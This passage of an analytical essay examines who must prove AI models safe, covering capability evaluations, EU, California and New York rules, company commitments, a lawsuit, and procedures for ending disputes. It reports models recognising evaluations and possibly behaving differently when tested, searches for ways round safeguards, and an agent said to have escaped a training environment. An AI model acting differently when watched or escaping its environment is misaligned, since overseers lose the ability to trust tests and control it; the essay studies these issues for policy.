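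This finding did not depend on the assumptions behind a null result. If a model breaks into a well-defended browser, it has the ability, however badly the testers prompted it. Such a finding is therefore a reliable trigger for a rule, but it may come late. OpenAI's precautions were useful because they began before the capability had been confirmed or ruled out.

The wording varies more when a company concludes that a model falls short. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as unable to help create novel chemical or biological weapons, because it did not improve on several weaknesses that had led to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. A critic can challenge that conclusion by showing that Opus 5.5 no longer has one of those weaknesses. On cyberattacks, Anthropic writes that it sees "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities. How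 much that statement proves depends entirely on how thoroughly the company looked for them.

Anthropic states that its internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz, who objected when Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for this risk, reports that METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If the threshold is a doubling, METR's estimate neither shows that Anthropic has crossed it nor rules it out. This evidence is therefore enough for a company that only has to say its measures do not show a doubling, but not for one that has to rule a doubling out.

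Outside evaluators also hedge their conclusions. METR (2026) wrote that it was "uncertain" but thought it "unlikely" that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. It had access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could also edit the summary before METR signed off on it. For the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. An evaluator in this position can challenge the developer's reasoning, but it will tend to share the developer's mistakes about elicitation because it starts from the developer's scores.

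Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An overall assessment suits evidence that comes in degrees, but makes it harder to say what result would have changed a decision. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce, without the model, the work participants did with Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel biological weapons, but complained that nobody had said what higher number would have reached it. If no figure counts as too high, each model can pass by being only a little better than the one before.

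### Tests that the model recognises

An evaluation that finds nothing is weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2's behaviour, it used tools that read the model's internal workings to look for signs that the model knew it was in a test and that this affected what it did. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored high on this measure, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so nobody outside the company can correct for it.

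Those audits tested what the model chooses to do, whereas a capability evaluation tests what it can do. Awareness spoils a capability evaluation only if the model also has some reason to fail. But the arithmetic is the same in both cases. Suppose a model passes 300 safety tests but recognises 43% of them as tests, and would have behaved worse in those if it hadn't. Discarding them leaves 171 tests and raises the bound from 1% to about 1.8%, which many approvers could accept.

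However, the model may recognise some kinds of test more often than others. A request for help with a nerve agent looks more like a test than a request for help with a spreadsheet, so the discarded tests could be the ones that mattered. Running more of the same tests would not help, because the model would recognise those as well. The developer would have to show that the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, for instance by comparing its behaviour in tests it recognised with its behaviour in similar tests it didn't.

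Developers have started to raise this defeater themselves. In the limitations of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that its models may have stronger covert capabilities. Six days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI revised it to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Neither admission determines which side loses the argument if the doubt remains.

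### Can a developer ever rule a danger out?

No finite number of tests can exclude every possible success, so a determined critic could always say that the danger was "not ruled out". If the default outcome were a ban, this would bring back the complaint from 2023 that the burden of proof is in effect a ban on AI.

Developers have met the burden when a model was well short of the threshold. Anthropic did so for 3.7 Sonnet, and for Opus 4 at the higher level of protection. Anthropic judged both cases itself, so they show only that a company can satisfy itself. Still, a large margin is a good answer to most doubts about elicitation. If a model solves 5% of the puzzles that apprentices solve, a critic has to suppose that the testers missed nearly everything it can do.

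The objection is much stronger near the threshold, where there is no margin left and ordinary doubts about prompts and tools are enough to keep the question open until somebody finds clear evidence of danger. Requiring safeguards unless tests rule out danger will therefore impose them too early on some models that don't need them. That may be acceptable if the safeguards are classifiers that occasionally block a legitimate biologist. If the only safeguard is to withhold the model, the regulator needs a much better reason to require it while the danger is still uncertain.

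The objection is also strong for models that might act on their own, because Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify the assumption that testers have fully elicited a model's capabilities. More testing won't fix this. A developer could reasonably ask what evidence would satisfy the approver, and if nobody knows how to produce it, the approver should say so before the tests begin. She would then be deciding whether to permit such models at all, and the developer shouldn't have to spend months on evaluations that can't affect that decision.

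If some result would be enough for approval, the approver can specify in advance what it is and how much elicitation she expects. This would answer Mowshowitz's question about the missing number, and critics would need a new reason to reopen the choice of test.

A developer that can't rule out a capability can also argue instead that its safeguards are good enough, as OpenAI did with Astra. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. The company relies on classifiers and monitoring to stop the rest. The evidence for such safeguards often includes another null result. Anthropic, for example, reported no evidence of a critical-severity way around the safeguards on Opus 5.5. The 3/n bound applies to that search too, and once the model is on sale, attackers can make far more attempts than the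 testers did.

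## Whom do AI laws and company commitments oblige to prove safety?

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws about frontier AI, but none requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model, even when the developer can't rule out a danger. An official who disagrees with the developer's decision has to act after the release. The laws do require developers to document what they have done about the risks, and the EU also requires them to justify it.

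### The European Union's presumption

In the European Commission's current text, *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a quantity that is fairly easy to check. Ten thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion operations a second, would take about 12 days to do that many. A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk, so its maker must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

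The maker can contest this under *Article 52*, also in the European Commission's text. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission must reject the arguments if they are not well enough substantiated and the maker has not shown that the model is an exception.

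This presumption is closer to Morgan's than to Thayer's, because the maker has to persuade the Commission as well as produce evidence. The Commission must reject arguments that are both poorly substantiated and unpersuasive, but the wording doesn't cover arguments that are well substantiated and still leave the Commission undecided. In that case the maker should probably lose, since it has to "demonstrate" the absence of risk and the exception is meant to be rare, though its lawyers could argue otherwise.

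Under the presumption, a maker can have extra duties before the Commission has proved what its model can do. To avoid them, the maker has to prove what the model cannot do. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the maker must argue from the model's capabilities. A company that used its computing power badly could do so by showing that its model scores far below others already on the market. The maker of a frontier model has no such comparison to offer, and its arguments will rarely succeed.

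A maker that loses can still sell its model but must meet the extra duties. Article 52 does not suspend those duties while the Commission considers the maker's arguments, so the maker gains nothing by prolonging the arguments.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when its training compute fell below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Here the initial burden of proof falls on the critic. Under *Article 90*, the panel needs a reason to suspect a risk and its alert must be "duly reasoned", so merely questioning whether the model is safe would not be enough.

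### Asking again

A maker can ask the Commission to reconsider such a designation after six months, if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. An argument it could have made before the decision does not qualify. The Commission must take the request into account, but it can choose whether to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the maker must wait another six months before asking again.

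This rule covers only models that the Commission has designated. A maker whose model passed the computing threshold submits its arguments with its notification, and Article 52 has no procedure for a second attempt. The Commission has no waiting period of its own, so it can decide not to designate a model in March and then designate it in April.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July but left the 2024 text of these rules unchanged.

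### What the EU code of practice makes a developer justify

The maker of a model with systemic risk must also show that it meets its duties. Most large developers do this through the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. A company that signs the safety chapter promises to release a model only after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable. It must set its criteria for acceptable risk in advance and leave a margin for error.

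The company then sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. From those conditions, the AI Office can see what a good objection would look like. For example, if a company writes that its case depends on nobody getting past its filter in less than 100 hours of trying, a tester who does it in 20 hours has a specific objection that the company can hardly dismiss as irrelevant.

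The code also contains something like the presumption imagined earlier for a model that is no more capable than one already on the market. Signatories normally have to bring in outside evaluators, but they can skip this step for a particular risk if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that went through the full process. They can demonstrate this partly by showing that the new model scores no higher on simple benchmarks.

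The AI Office can reject the justification, but the developer doesn't have to wait for its decision before releasing the model. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, and a developer that sends an interim version can deliver the full report up to 15 working days later.

If the European Commission is not satisfied, it can demand documents and test the model itself. It can require new safeguards if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so at that stage it too bears a burden of proof. It can also restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

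Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025. According to the text of the Act in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, they must then "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", unless they follow an official European standard, in which case they are presumed to comply. Signing the code doesn't create that presumption, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies, so the company doesn't have to devise its own.

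### California and New York ask for disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

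The EU code requires companies that sign it to argue that the risks are acceptable. SB 53 requires companies to explain how they assessed the risks, but the assessment doesn't have to find them acceptable. The law also requires companies to follow their own frameworks and prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

If a company breaks one of these rules, the state's attorney general has to prove in court, to the ordinary civil standard, that it broke the law or its own promise, but not that its model is dangerous. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Specific promises are easier to enforce. If a company has written "We will pause if the model scores above 40% on this test", a single score can show that it should have paused. It is almost impossible to prove that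 a company broke a promise such as "We will take appropriate measures", so a cautious lawyer has good reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

A false statement is lawful if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The statute does not specify who has to prove good faith, but California courts usually put the burden of proving an exception on the party that relies on it.

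*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examines the first year of SB 53. It describes a dilemma: legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 addresses this by relying on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what they say. This resembles Cotra's view that evidence should come before arguments about whether it is good enough.

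The report says California must decide at the start, among other things, which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. The level of detail required will determine how heavy the burden of production is. The report also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. Until it does, the state will rely more on what companies tell it than on its own checks.

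SB 53 puts a heavy burden of persuasion on developers in one provision, which protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. An employee who sues over her dismissal must show that her report more likely than not contributed to it. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a standard between the usual civil standard and the criminal one, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If the judge is undecided on this point, the company loses, whereas Joyce Burdine's employer only had to produce a reason. Since employees may be the only critics who have seen the test logs, this rule could bring out more evidence than the published summaries do.

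The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general would still have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendments dropped the ban and brought the rest close to California's law.

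RAISE is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The attorney general must prove any breach, and the penalty for a repeat breach can reach $3 million. Illinois has adopted similar rules, according to Singer and colleagues.

### What companies have promised to show

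Some company commitments are stricter on paper than these laws. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* committed the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it had "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, the commitment also covered development. Anyone at OpenAI who wants to release such a model therefore has to persuade the company's own leadership. The framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 placed a similar burden on the teams that run its training.

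On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Passing each limit, they wrote, "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026). Every frontier developer would share this burden.

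The word "demonstrating" puts the burden of persuasion on the developer, but the proposal does not specify who decides whether the developer has met it. Altman and Brockman say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". But a company that pauses voluntarily can also resume whenever it chooses.

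The proposal does come with a suggested yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives probability p to the word that actually comes next. Its loss on that word is −ln p, and its perplexity over a whole text is

perplexity = e^(average loss)

If the model always gives the right word a probability of 1/10, its average loss is about 2.3 and its perplexity is 10, as if it were picking at random from ten words. Better models have lower perplexity.

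Like the EU's computing threshold, this would trigger the rule without any argument about what counts as dangerous. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss ignores the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, so it misses much of what makes models capable. It is also easy to game, and limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

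The drawbacks matter because a developer only has to demonstrate its safeguards when its model reaches a limit. If perplexity is the only measure, a developer can keep its model's perplexity just above the limit, make the model more capable in other ways, and never have to demonstrate those safeguards.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much models can still improve under such a limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved over time at about 52% of the rate of the best models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, two years under a fixed limit would still allow about one year's worth of ordinary progress. Ivanov warns that it may not hold for them, especially once a limit gives them a reason to look for other ways to improve. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as limits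 based on loss "and other measurements", which would restrict some of this remaining progress, depending on what the other measurements are.

### A lawsuit that puts the burden on the critics

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company under California's law against unfair business practices, asking a court in San Francisco to halt the development of new frontier models. In a civil case like this the plaintiffs have to prove the facts their claim depends on, so if the judge cannot tell whether the companies are breaking the law, development continues.

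The nonprofits have never had access to the companies' unreleased models, so they rely heavily on the companies' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites a filing with the US securities regulator in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

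This is a clever way to meet a burden of production, because a company can hardly dismiss its own chief executive as uninformed. It helps less with the burden of persuasion. Amodei's 25% estimate was not about any particular model, so it can't show that one exceeds the 1% threshold in the earlier example. The judge also has to decide whether the companies' conduct is unlawful, not whether the risk is worth taking. The nonprofits can at least argue that they need only show that the companies are more likely than not creating a risk the law forbids, not that a catastrophe is more likely than not.

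Some of the nonprofits' claims should be easier to prove than others. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint alleges five unlawful practices. One is deploying systems that hack into other people's computers, and there are documented incidents of this. Another is developing AI that improves itself, where the harm is still a prediction. Proof of the hacking might justify an order against that practice without justifying a halt to all development.

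Like other private plaintiffs under this law, the nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property because of the practices they complain about. That same month, the challengers to the new asbestos ban lost because they did not meet a similar requirement.

No court had ruled on the nonprofits' suit by 13 November. Florida's September motion to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight was also pending. OpenAI paused its training after Florida filed, but it has also linked the pause to an agent that escaped from a training environment, so it is hard to know whether the motion made any difference.

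Bot Mutiny mentions another suit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company of illegally agreeing to *slow* AI development. A developer that agrees to common limits could be sued both for the agreement and for the research it continues.

### Should developers have to prove safety?

The nonprofits assert in their complaint that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products as inevitable (quoted in Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). This is right about new drugs but gives too much credit to other industries, such as the makers of asbestos products.

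A better argument is that developers have the most control over the danger. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the size of the risk depends on which safeguards a developer builds, how it tests them and whether it holds a model back when something looks wrong. The developer also has the evidence on all three. Amodei wants legislation that requires risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on the speed of development. Altman and Brockman add that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones.

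Disclosure may not be enough to make developers prove safety. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. Among other things, she wants companies to be required to fix the faults testers find. A developer that may release a model even after it fails a test has only a burden of production.

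Opponents worry most about competitors who would not bear the burden. President Donald Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves and wants to keep the United States ahead of China. Amodei shares some of this concern and rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The objection is stronger the more the burden slows a company down. Publishing a framework takes a large developer little time, but having to prove safety before each release could delay it by months.

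Another objection is that the maker of a general-purpose technology can't prove how other people will use it. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, made this point in 2024 against an earlier California bill, comparing AI models to electric motors, which go into both blenders and guided bombs. He thought the law should regulate applications instead. The comparison is a good argument against making developers prove that nobody will ever misuse a model, which would be a devil's proof (one that is impossible to give), but a weaker argument against making them address whether a model gives a novice significant help with a biological weapon. The developer can at least test for that, and nobody downstream is better placed to answer the question.

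Some people also distrust calls for regulation that come from AI companies. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. A duty to write long risk reports would be easier for a company that already writes them than for a new competitor. California's revenue threshold exempts small developers from the heaviest duties, but a well-funded newcomer can exceed it quickly.

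These objections are much stronger against a burden of persuasion than against a burden of production, and legislators have mostly imposed burdens of production. Of the laws and commitments in the table, only the two voluntary commitments block a release when the developer fails to persuade others that its model is safe.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who must prove what | Standard | Default outcome |
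| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU presumption | Training above 10²⁵ operations | The maker, that the model poses no systemic risk | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" that demonstrate it | Sale allowed, with extra duties |
| EU reassessment | The Commission has designated a model | The maker, that the model no longer poses systemic risk | New, detailed reasons, after six months | The designation stays |
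| EU code of practice | A signatory releases a model with systemic risk | The maker, that the risks are acceptable | The maker's own criteria, which the AI Office can reject | Release goes ahead unless the Commission intervenes |
| SB 53, disclosure | A large developer releases a frontier model | The attorney general, that the developer broke the rules | More probable than not | Release goes ahead, with no penalty |
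| SB 53, retaliation | An employee sues | The employee, that her report contributed; then the company, that it would have acted anyway | More probable than not; then clear and convincing | The employee loses the first point if it is undecided, the company the second |
| RAISE, from January 2027 | A large developer releases a frontier model | The attorney general, that the developer broke the rules | More probable than not | Release goes ahead, with no penalty |
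| OpenAI's 2025 framework | A model reaches High or Critical capability | OpenAI's staff, to its leadership, that the risks are small enough | "Sufficiently minimized" | No release |
| OpenAI's November 2026 proposal | A developer wants to pass an agreed limit | The developer, to a judge not yet named | "Sufficient safeguards" | The developer stays below the limit, if anyone enforces it |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | The nonprofits sue | The nonprofits, that the companies' practices are unlawful | More probable than not | Development continues |

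## How can a dispute be made to end when one side gains from delay?

Under most of the laws above, a release goes ahead while people are still arguing about its safety, so a developer can win by keeping the argument going. If the law instead blocked the release until the argument ended, critics could win the same way.

A critic can delay a release with little work. Suppose a regulator has 40 days to review an AI model, and a critic takes an hour to write a challenge that the developer takes two days to answer. The developer has time for only 20 answers, so if the critic spends 21 hours writing 21 challenges, at least one will still be open on day 40. If an open challenge blocks the release, the critic can block it without having found anything wrong.

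Now suppose the regulator approves the model unless somebody shows by day 40 that a claim in its safety case is false. The developer takes an hour to write a claim, and the critic takes two days to check it. If the developer makes 200 claims, the critic can check only 20. If only one claim is false and she doesn't know where to look, she has a 10% chance of finding it.

Moving the burden of persuasion therefore only changes who gains from delay. Extra staff don't help much either. A developer with ten times as many people could answer 200 challenges, but a critic could still beat it with 201 hours of writing. AI may speed up both jobs, but flooding the other side with challenges works as long as answering a challenge takes much longer than writing one.

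A critic with 21 sincere doubts would also use up the 40 days, so a rule that stops critics from stalling with many objections may also keep her from raising hers.

### Capping the number of challenges

If the critic may bring only ten challenges, the developer can answer them all in 20 days. American federal courts cap the questions that each side may ask before a trial. A party may send an opponent at most 25 written questions, a limit still in force in November 2026 according to Crushendo's *FRCP 33 Interrogatories*. Each side may also question up to ten people in person, each for up to seven hours on one day, according to the Middle District of Florida federal court's guidance for lawyers. The total is at most 70 hours, unless the judge allows more.

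Before 2000 the rules set no time limit on questioning. The law firm Jenner & Block (2006) describes a 1998 case in which a woman suing a shop chain had already answered questions for seven and a half hours when the other side told her to come back "from day to day until completed". She asked the court to stop the questioning after six more hours. The court refused because no rule set a limit.

Lawyers get around a cap on questions by packing several into one. The 25-question rule therefore counts each separate sub-question, but judges must decide case by case which ones are separate. A critic with one challenge left could likewise write "The tests were inadequate" and list thirty reasons. A word limit like the one on the AI critics would prevent that, but it would also make complicated objections harder to explain.

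A side can also get round a cap by adding people. The limit on written questions applies to each party, so four plaintiffs can send the same defendant 100 questions, but the limit on interviews applies to a whole side, so adding people doesn't raise it. If a regulator allows ten challenges per critic, three critics can make 30, ten more than the developer can answer. A limit of ten for all critics together avoids this, but then they have to agree on which ten to make, and an ally of the developer could use up some of them.

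Caps on claims are harder to set. Federal appeals courts generally limit a main brief to 13,000 words, and a similar limit would stop a developer from overwhelming the critic with material. But a safety case may need 200 claims, and a developer allowed only 20 could merge them into broader ones that take longer to check.

### Asking for evidence first

A regulator could refuse to hear challenges that lack specific evidence. If a critic needs two days to find the evidence for each challenge, she needs 42 days to prepare 21 of them and can't finish in time. The requirement is fair only if she can see the test logs.

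It also creates work for whoever checks the evidence. If a quick look takes half an hour, a thousand worthless challenges take 500 hours, so they overwhelm the regulator's staff instead of the developer. California courts reduce this work by screening people with a record of failed lawsuits. A judge can declare someone a vexatious litigant if, for example, she has lost at least five lawsuits within seven years while representing herself. The court can then forbid her to sue again without a lawyer unless a senior judge gives permission, which is granted only if the case appears to have merit and isn't meant to harass or delay.

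First-time critics face no such restriction. But a review of an AI model lasts weeks, and a critic with a clean record could do all the damage in a single review.

### Giving each side its own clock

Some judges give each side a fixed amount of trial time, counted as on a chess clock. In the 2012 patent trial between Apple and Samsung, each side had 25 hours to present its evidence and question the other side's witnesses.

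A literal chess clock would make it easier for a critic to flood the developer with challenges. Suppose each side gets 20 days, which run only while it is working. If the critic takes an hour to write each challenge and the developer takes two days to answer it, the developer runs out of time after ten answers. The critic therefore needs only 11 hours to write more challenges than the developer can answer.

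Trial judges avoid this by counting the time spent on an answer against the side that asked the question. Under that rule, each challenge uses an hour of the critic's time plus the two days that the developer needs to reply, so her 20 days allow only nine challenges. But the developer then gains by answering slowly, like a witness who rambles to use up the other side's time. The federal rule on interviews before trial, which EDRM's *Rule 30* reproduces, addresses this by requiring the court to allow extra time if the witness or anyone else "impedes or delays the examination". A regulator could simply deduct two days from the critic's time for each challenge, however long the developer took.

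A time limit also doesn't cover the work lawyers do outside the courtroom. Near the end of the Apple trial, Apple listed 22 more witnesses it might call, although it had less than four hours left. Samsung's lawyers had to take the list seriously even though Apple couldn't have called most of the witnesses on it.

Time limits suit challenges better than claims. If the time a critic needs to check each claim counted against the developer's limit, 20 days would allow the developer only nine claims, far too few for a safety case.

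### Closing a point once somebody has decided it

If the critic may raise the same challenge again after losing, the critic can spend all 40 days on a single doubt. Courts prevent this through issue preclusion. Once a court has decided a question that the parties actually contested, and its judgment depended on the answer, those parties can't dispute the question again in another case. Similarly, under EU rules, a maker needs new reasons to reopen a designation after six months.

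Such rules normally bind only people who have already had a chance to argue their case. Greg Herrick, an antique aircraft enthusiast, sued the US Federal Aviation Administration for the plans of a 1930s plane and lost. Less than a month later his friend Brent Taylor, with the same lawyer, sued for the same plans. The Supreme Court considered a closely related rule in *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008) and held that Herrick's defeat did not bind Taylor unless he was acting as Herrick's agent or another narrow exception applied. The government had warned that an almost unlimited number of people could bring such cases, but the Court expected that few would pay to repeat a case somebody else had lost.

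That expectation is reasonable for lawsuits but not for challenges that take an hour to write. A regulator could publish every challenge with its answer and require anyone who repeats one to explain what is wrong with the answer. This rule would also stop new critics from reopening a point if they had nothing to add. It must still let critics with something to add reopen the point, because otherwise a developer could shut out a damaging objection by getting an ally to raise it badly and lose on purpose.

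Closing points doesn't help against a critic who has 21 different challenges.

### Charging for challenges that fail

California also lets a defendant ask the court to make a vexatious litigant deposit money for the defendant's expenses, if the litigant has no reasonable chance of winning. If the litigant doesn't deposit the money, the court dismisses the case.

Suppose the critic must leave a deposit with each challenge and loses it if the challenge fails. If a competitor would earn $1 million from the delay and needs 21 challenges to cause it, the deposit must exceed about $48,000 to make the delay unprofitable. An honest reviewer who files ten challenges and is right about three would lose $336,000 on the other seven. Few universities or charities could afford that, but a competitor might accept the loss if the delay was worth more to it than the regulator had guessed.

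### Setting a deadline that nobody can extend

The US Senate shows how hard it is to write a deadline that covers every form of delay. Since 1917 it has been able to end debate through a procedure called cloture, which since 1975 has usually required the votes of three-fifths of all senators, normally 60. After a successful vote, each senator could speak for only one hour, but time spent on votes and roll calls didn't count. In 1977 Senators James Abourezk and Howard Metzenbaum used this gap to delay a bill on natural gas prices for days with hundreds of amendments. The Senate responded in 1979 with a 100-hour limit that included votes and roll calls, and cut it to 30 hours in 1986.

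A deadline also needs a default outcome. The FDA aims to act on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months and on 90% of urgent ones within six. For most new kinds of drug, these periods start after a 60-day initial check. By the deadline, the agency normally either approves the drug or sends the company a letter listing what is missing. If it does neither, the drug stays off the market.

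This default gave other companies a reason to delay. Makers of brand-name drugs learned to file petitions with the FDA raising doubts about cheaper copies, which delayed some copies from reaching patients. In 2007 Congress barred such petitions from delaying an approval unless the agency finds that a delay is necessary to protect public health. The agency must answer the petition within a fixed time, now 150 days. The petitioner must also state when it learned of the information it relies on, which makes it risky to hold an objection back until the last moment.

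The 2007 law would work well in the model. The critic could still write 21 challenges, but an open challenge would block the release only if someone decided it was serious enough. That decision takes less work than a full answer, though a regulator who makes it in a hurry will sometimes approve a dangerous AI model.

### Halving a dispute until one step is left

Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which two parties disagree about the result of a long computation and the referee lacks the computing power to repeat it. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum, 2013) presents a solution in which the referee is certain to learn the right answer as long as at least one party is honest.

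Van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, in *VerSum*, describe how the referee finds the error. For a computation of a million steps, it works much like the debate about prime numbers:

1. Both parties start from the same program and the same data, but report different results after step 1,000,000.
2. The referee asks each of them for the state of the computer after step 500,000. To keep this short, they send a fingerprint of the state, which they can't change later.
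3. If the fingerprints match, the parties first disagree somewhere in the second half, so the referee asks about step 750,000. If they differ, the disagreement began in the first half, and the referee asks about step 250,000.
4. After 20 rounds only one step is left, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The parties agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it. The referee carries out the step and sees who is wrong.

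A dispute over a billion-step program would take only 30 rounds. Neither party can flood the other with new objections, because each round leaves a single stretch of steps in dispute and nobody can go back to the rest. A dishonest party also can't hide its error as it could in an obfuscated argument, since the honest party has run the program and knows the correct state after every step. The dispute has to end if each move has a time limit.

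### When one attacker poses as many

Halving settles a dispute between two parties, but dealing with hundreds of opponents one after another can still take a very long time, and on the internet a single attacker can pose as all of them.

This became a practical problem for Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. About once an hour, someone posts a claim to Ethereum about the results of Arbitrum's transactions and backs it with a deposit. The claim is presumed correct, so Ethereum accepts it if nobody disputes it for about a week, and people can then withdraw their money. But a dispute delays everyone's withdrawals, so an attacker can do damage just by prolonging one.

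Under the 2018 design, a claimant had to defeat every challenger in turn, because a dishonest challenger might lose on purpose to protect a false claim. In *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups*, Ed Felten, a co-founder of Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, explains that an attacker could keep the network from ever moving forward by repeating the same false claim and sacrificing a deposit each time.

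The version that went live in 2020 guaranteed that the true claim would win eventually, but an attacker could delay the win. The attacker backs a false claim while several confederates back the true one. The attacker arranges to face the confederates first, and each loses on purpose, as slowly as the rules permit, before an honest participant gets a turn. Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues calculate in *BoLD* (2024) that an attacker with N deposits can cause a delay of roughly 2N challenge periods, where a challenge period is the time each side has for its moves. With periods of a week, eight deposits would hold up withdrawals for about 16 weeks. Felten's earlier estimate was about half that.

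Arbitrum's first defence was to let only an approved group of well-known parties post and dispute claims. A regulator could approve critics in the same way, but the public would then have to trust whoever chose them.

*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) proposes a knockout tournament. Rival claims meet in pairs, and about half of them are eliminated in each round. One true claim among eight false ones needs to survive only four rounds, and doubling the number of false claims adds one more round.

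### How BoLD limits the total delay

BoLD, the system that replaced Arbitrum's earlier rules, runs all the disputes at the same time. It can do this because each claim includes fingerprints of every intermediate state as well as the final result. When someone challenges part of a true claim, there is only one correct move, and anyone who has run the computation can make it. A confederate can no longer defeat a true claim by losing on purpose, because an honest stranger can take over its defence.

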